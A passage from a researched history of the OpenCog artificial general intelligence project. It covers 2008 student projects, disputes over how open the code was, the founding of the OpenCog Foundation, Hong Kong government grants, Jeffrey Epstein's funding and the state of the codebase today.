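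| Paul Cao | Lucio Coelho | Feature selection for predicting genetic disease |

HyperGraphDB is a database for networks whose links, like OpenCog's, can join any number of items. Goertzel described OpenBiomind, a toolkit for analysing biological data, as OpenCog's sister project.

Goertzel and OpenCog's wiki both give the number of students as eleven, which matches the number of places in the 2009 call. None of these sources names the student missing from Google's directory. Perhaps one student withdrew and Google removed the entry, but this is a guess.

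At least one student started well before the summer. In March, Novik told Looks that he had read Looks's dissertation and asked for more reading on the Pleasure Algorithm (Novik 2008, *GSoC*). Looks warned him that the MOSES code was "rather messy at the moment" and promised a cleaner version by the summer.

### What the students achieved

Goertzel's November report for Google's blog describes only four projects, which he chose from the most successful. He considered Marić's the best of them. A parser has to find a set of links between words that obeys all the rules of grammar. Marić turned this into a Boolean satisfiability problem. Each possible link becomes a statement that is either true or false, each rule becomes a condition on those statements, and a general-purpose solver searches for a combination that meets every condition. Goertzel reported that this found the best parses faster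 than the old algorithm, but he gave no timings. The work needed another couple of months, and Marić had resumed it.

Marcondes had signed up to work on Bayesian and causal networks, but all the results Goertzel reported were from porting. Marcondes sorted PLN's rules and formulas into separate files, resolved many design problems and helped to get OpenCog running on Apple's Mac OS. The change was probably sensible, because an extension to PLN would have been of little use to OpenCog before PLN itself worked there. In July 2014 Goertzel wrote in *Making OpenCog more developer friendly* that the team planned to rewrite PLN, and eventually RelEx, to make more use of AtomSpace.

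Of the two OpenBiomind students, Sanghvi wrote a graphical interface in Java for biologists who didn't want to type commands, and his blog shows it running a complete analysis by about August. Cao worked on recursive feature selection, which finds the measurements that best predict a disease by repeatedly discarding the least useful ones and analyzing the rest again. Goertzel wrote that the results on real data "seem good", again without giving figures. He was not a neutral judge, since he also ran the bioinformatics firm Biomind and was writing to thank the company that had paid for the work. OpenBiomind stayed in use for a while, and by March 2009 another programmer had connected MOSES to it.

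### The October meeting

In May, two days after outsiders could first download the code, Hart suggested a developers' workshop. The workshop, CogDev2008, took place in October 2008 at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. Thirty people attended, partly because of interest from the Singularity Summit, according to OpenCog's wiki. Goertzel had given a presentation at the summit with graphics by Pitt. People who couldn't travel could follow Goertzel's weekly online tutorials on OpenCogPrime, which continued into February 2009.

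### Was the code really open?

Some people who tried OpenCog made little progress with it. In a LessWrong forum discussion from about 2011, *Has anyone here ever tried to contribute to the OpenCog project?*, a commenter named Louie wrote that the open code lacked "huge components" that belonged to Novamente. He said that nobody could compile or run it and accused Goertzel of withholding the missing parts until someone paid him.

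OpenCog's developers denied this angrily. One of them, who described himself as a leader of the project, said all the major features had come out during 2008 and 2009 as programmers ported and cleaned them up. Some other features existed only in code that Novamente had written in a hurry for commercial contracts, and it was easier to write those again. Another developer said OpenCog needed no proprietary additions at all.

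Louie then explained that he was describing the version he had downloaded in November 2009. It had looked mostly empty to him, and according to comments in the code, pieces were missing because Novamente hadn't yet released them. He had never asked for help, since he expected condescending replies or a request for money.

Louie's claim that nobody could compile the code is wrong. Gama had published Ubuntu packages of OpenCog in September 2008, and Launchpad builds such packages on its own servers from uploaded source code. Pitt was running PLN inside OpenCog that autumn. But Louie may well have failed to compile it himself. Even Heljakka, who had built Novamente's code on Windows in 2007 without serious trouble, got 104 errors compiling OpenCog in August 2008 before his compiler crashed. One of the developers on LessWrong admitted that they received a lot of emails from people who couldn't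 compile it.

Louie's claim about the missing pieces is better supported. MOSES had been in the main code for only eight months when he downloaded it, and in March 2009 Geisweiller was still waiting for someone to finish porting the PetBrain. Some of the comments Louie saw may have been out of date, but others were quite plausibly accurate.

Much less evidence supports the accusation about hostages. Moving PLN took a paid programmer and a student months of work, with help from one of its original developers, which is enough to explain a slow release. Money did affect who could work on OpenCog. By 2011 a team in Hong Kong had a two-year grant for it, and some students in a Chinese laboratory were also contributing, but most of the others could work on it only through loosely related contracts.

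Louie had also mistakenly concluded that he would have to be hired, or work his way into an inner circle, before he could contribute. Contributors had to sign the Institute's licensing agreement, but Waddington and the Summer of Code students had taken part without joining Novamente. Still, the regular developers were a small group who mostly knew each other from earlier work, and a newcomer who read the code without writing to the list could easily have got the same impression.

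## How the OpenCog Foundation was set up

An open-source project is a group of people who share code under a licence. It has no legal existence, so without a foundation it has to rely on other organisations to open a bank account, own a copyright or sign a contract. A foundation can do these things because it is a corporation, and it continues to exist when a founder or sponsor leaves.

### Who acted for OpenCog before 2011

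In 2008 OpenCog relied on the Singularity Institute for funding, its place in Google's Summer of Code and its contributor agreement. Novamente provided some of its staff. When the Institute lost interest, OpenCog needed new funding and a new legal home.

A third body, the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, may have helped. It was another nonprofit connected with Goertzel, and LittleSis, an online database of ties between organisations and influential people, lists it among the supporters of OpenCog's "ongoing development". But the same sentence lists SingularityNET, which didn't exist until 2017, so it is poor evidence for 2008. It also doesn't specify whether the support was money, and there is no sign that any payment passed through the institute.

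By August 2009 Goertzel was looking for funds elsewhere. In an email to the financier Jeffrey Epstein, which the US Justice Department later released, he wrote that OpenCog had some participants whether or not he could pay for their work. He added that it would be more active if "Novamente, you, Dan or someone" provided funding. He didn't mention the Singularity Institute as a possible funder.

### The founding and the rules

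The OpenCog Foundation began "as a formal entity" in 2011, according to its description of itself, which LittleSis copied in about 2019. This is the best evidence for the founding date. The foundation's purposes were to foster research, guide the project's development and encourage universities and research centres to adopt the framework.

By 2014 the foundation had taken the Singularity Institute's old place in Google's programme, with nine student projects in 2014 and fourteen in 2015. Its entries for both years describe a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware, whose members elect the board. Membership required substantial contributions to OpenCog, a request to join and the board's approval.

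These rules gave the people who did the work a say in who ran the foundation, which they had never had at Novamente or the Singularity Institute. But the board also decided who could vote, so a board that expected to lose an election could in principle have turned away new members, though existing members could still have voted against it. The entries don't give the number of members or the length of a board term, so it is hard to tell how much the elections mattered in practice.

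There were no members yet to elect the first board, so it must have been chosen another way. In Delaware, the person who files the incorporation papers normally names the first directors or chooses them soon afterwards. Goertzel is an obvious candidate, but the evidence for his position is from much later. His curriculum vitae, *Goertzel CV May 2021*, lists him as chairman.

Web searches turn up no certificate of incorporation, bylaws, list of first directors or tax filing for the foundation. Some of these documents may well be in Delaware's corporate register or the records of the US Internal Revenue Service. Without them, the day of incorporation and the names of the first directors are unknown.

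The foundation's tax status is also unknown. A Delaware nonprofit corporation generally has to apply to the IRS to become a charity that can receive tax-deductible gifts, and neither of Google's entries mentions an application.

### Why some sources give 2008

The 2008 date for the foundation comes from confusing it with the project. LittleSis, for example, dates the foundation's tie to Novamente to 2008, but the note under that date is about Novamente's release of its source code. Other reference entries list the foundation as OpenCog's developer next to the software's 2008 release date, which makes the two easy to confuse.

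The same database lists the foundation as working with Hong Kong Polytechnic University in 2010. Its source is an announcement that OpenCog published on 26 October 2010, which LittleSis reproduces and which doesn't mention a foundation. A May 2011 progress report on the work doesn't mention one either, and describes the work as a collaboration between the university and Novamente. Both documents are consistent with a founding date of 2011.

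### The Hong Kong grants

In October, Goertzel reported that OpenCog had at least minimal funding for the next couple of years. According to the announcement that month, this was because the Hong Kong government's Innovation and Technology Fund had awarded a grant to M-Lab, a digital entertainment laboratory at the university, to develop intelligent characters for video games. The two-year project had US$380,000, most of it from the government. OpenCog called it the largest funded OpenCog research project up to then.

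Two of the university's staff, Gino Yu and Wilson Yuen, were to lead the project, and Goertzel would oversee the AI work. Pitt moved from New Zealand to become its technical lead. He and another OpenCog contributor from New Zealand, Jared Wigmore, worked there with graduate students from Xiamen University in mainland China.

The progress report, *OpenCog Hong Kong Project* (2011), describes a character the team was trying to build in a world resembling the game Minecraft. The character would watch another one build steps to reach a high object, then work out that steps could help it elsewhere, or find another way up if it had nothing to build them with. The team wanted it to learn this with OpenCog's general methods, though a programmer could easily have written a special routine. By May 2011 they had connected OpenCog to a new game engine and made it possible to write MindAgents in Python,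 an easier language than C++. They hoped to demonstrate the character that August but weren't sure they would be ready.

The government paid 90% of the cost and Novamente had to pay the other 10%, about $40,000. Epstein's foundation supplied the first $20,000 by giving it to the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, which passed it on to Novamente. The team had expected the second $20,000 to be due in September 2011 but learned that the government wanted it by the end of May. They explained this in the progress report they wrote for Epstein's foundation.

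At least two more grants followed. In a proposal to Epstein's foundation, *Creating Intelligent Humanoid Robots*, Goertzel (2013) wrote that the Hong Kong government had awarded HK$2.6 million, or about US$342,000, for work on robots in 2013 and 2014. A company would have to add US$38,000. The grant would pay for six junior researchers, and according to LittleSis, the robot maker Hanson Robokind contributed two humanoid robots. Another grant, for 2014 and 2015, was for work on conversation in ordinary language. Goertzel expected the two grants together to support ten programmers in 2014.

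Novamente also did commercial work with OpenCog. One project, with the Electric Sheep Company, produced virtual dogs for Second Life that could learn tricks by imitation. The companies never launched them because the market for virtual worlds declined. OpenCog's announcement mentions other commercial projects in language and data analysis but doesn't give their value.

### Epstein's money

A Florida court had convicted Epstein in 2008 of offences that included soliciting prostitution from a minor, so all his known support for OpenCog came after his conviction. In February 2026, after the Justice Department released his correspondence, Goertzel, in *Goertzel vs Epstein*, put the total he had received at about $360,000 over roughly seventeen years. The essay lists the payments by year. Grouped by purpose, they are:

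| Purpose | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship for Goertzel at the University of New Mexico | 2001 | $100,000 |
| Six months' work by Goertzel on a book | 2009 | about $50,000 |
| Conferences and a videographer | 2009, 2016 | $15,000 |
| Donations through Humanity+ | 2011, 2013 | $40,000 |
| Company share of OpenCog's Hong Kong grants | 2013–2015 | $100,000 |
| AI laboratory in Ethiopia | 2014 | $25,000 |
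| Analysis of data for longevity research | 2015 | $30,000 |

Only the Hong Kong payments were clearly for OpenCog's development. iCog Labs, the laboratory in Ethiopia, worked partly on OpenCog and partly for paying customers. The book payment supported Goertzel's writing of *Engineering General Intelligence*, published in 2014. The book grew out of the OpenCogPrime design, so the payment helped OpenCog indirectly. The fellowship came seven years before OpenCog existed.

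Goertzel reconstructed the list mostly from the released emails and warned that some details might be wrong. For example, it includes only $10,000 for 2010 and 2011, although the progress report had recorded $20,000. He also wrote that about $100,000 of the total came after Epstein's 2008 sentence and the rest before. The list has $100,000 before and $260,000 after, so he seems to have swapped the two.

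Mycroft found a similar sum for OpenCog in *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong*, an investigation for the *South China Morning Post*. He reviewed nearly 800 pages of the files and found that Epstein had committed at least US$113,000 between 2010 and 2015, which helped Goertzel secure at least HK$8.9 million (about US$1.14 million) in government grants. If the grants made up 90% of the total, the remaining 10% would be roughly US$127,000. On these figures, Epstein covered most of what Novamente was supposed to contribute.

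Goertzel had hoped for much more, and in 2013 he sent Epstein a proposal asking for $480,000 over two years to hire senior staff and rent a larger space. That November, in an email titled *Publicity, funding, book published, AGI, etc*, he told Epstein that people kept congratulating him on a windfall because of Epstein's press releases, and that he had to disappoint them. He asked for help with the company share of the two current grants, which he said he could otherwise cover only by cashing in his small university pension. According to EpsteinWiki, a volunteer site that indexes the files, a proposed gift of $300,000 also fell through in December 2014.

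Mycroft found no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes. Goertzel wrote that he had believed Epstein's account of the conviction without checking it, and that he regrets taking the money.

None of this money is known to have gone to the OpenCog Foundation. The Hong Kong government's grants went to the university, and Epstein's contributions to the first grant went through Humanity+ to Novamente. Epstein was still giving through Humanity+ in 2013, two years after OpenCog got its own foundation. Goertzel doesn't explain why, though Humanity+ may have been more convenient for donors.

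One document, a draft website for Epstein called *JEFFREY EPTEIN.NET*, does list the OpenCog Foundation among the organisations he backed, but his publicity isn't reliable on such points. In August 2014, when Epstein's staff were preparing an article about iCog Labs, Goertzel had to tell them that Epstein hadn't funded it. All the money Epstein's foundation had given for OpenCog had gone towards the 10% share in Hong Kong. Goertzel said he still didn't mind a press release linking Epstein with the laboratory, since Epstein had been so generous to him. The $25,000 for Ethiopia in his list was therefore probably a later gift.

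### The foundation and the code today

The foundation's present role is unclear. CoinDesk's *Dr Ben Goertzel* (2024), a conference biography, lists Goertzel as the leader of both it and the SingularityNET Foundation, which is behind SingularityNET, a network for AI services that he founded in 2017. SingularityNET has been a major financial supporter of OpenCog and is now developing Hyperon, a rewrite of the system. The older code is hosted separately on GitHub, where OpenCog's main page lists Vepstas as the contact for volunteers and commercial customers and doesn't mention the foundation. The page describes AtomSpace as active and supported "as of 2025", but it lists PLN, attention allocation, RelEx and the original MOSES among the project's "fossils", which nobody maintains. It still lists a version of MOSES adapted to AtomSpace as a promising but unfinished project. Most of the components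 that the first developers brought over from Novamente are no longer in active use, and even AtomSpace may have changed a great deal since 2008, though there is no count of how many lines from that year remain.
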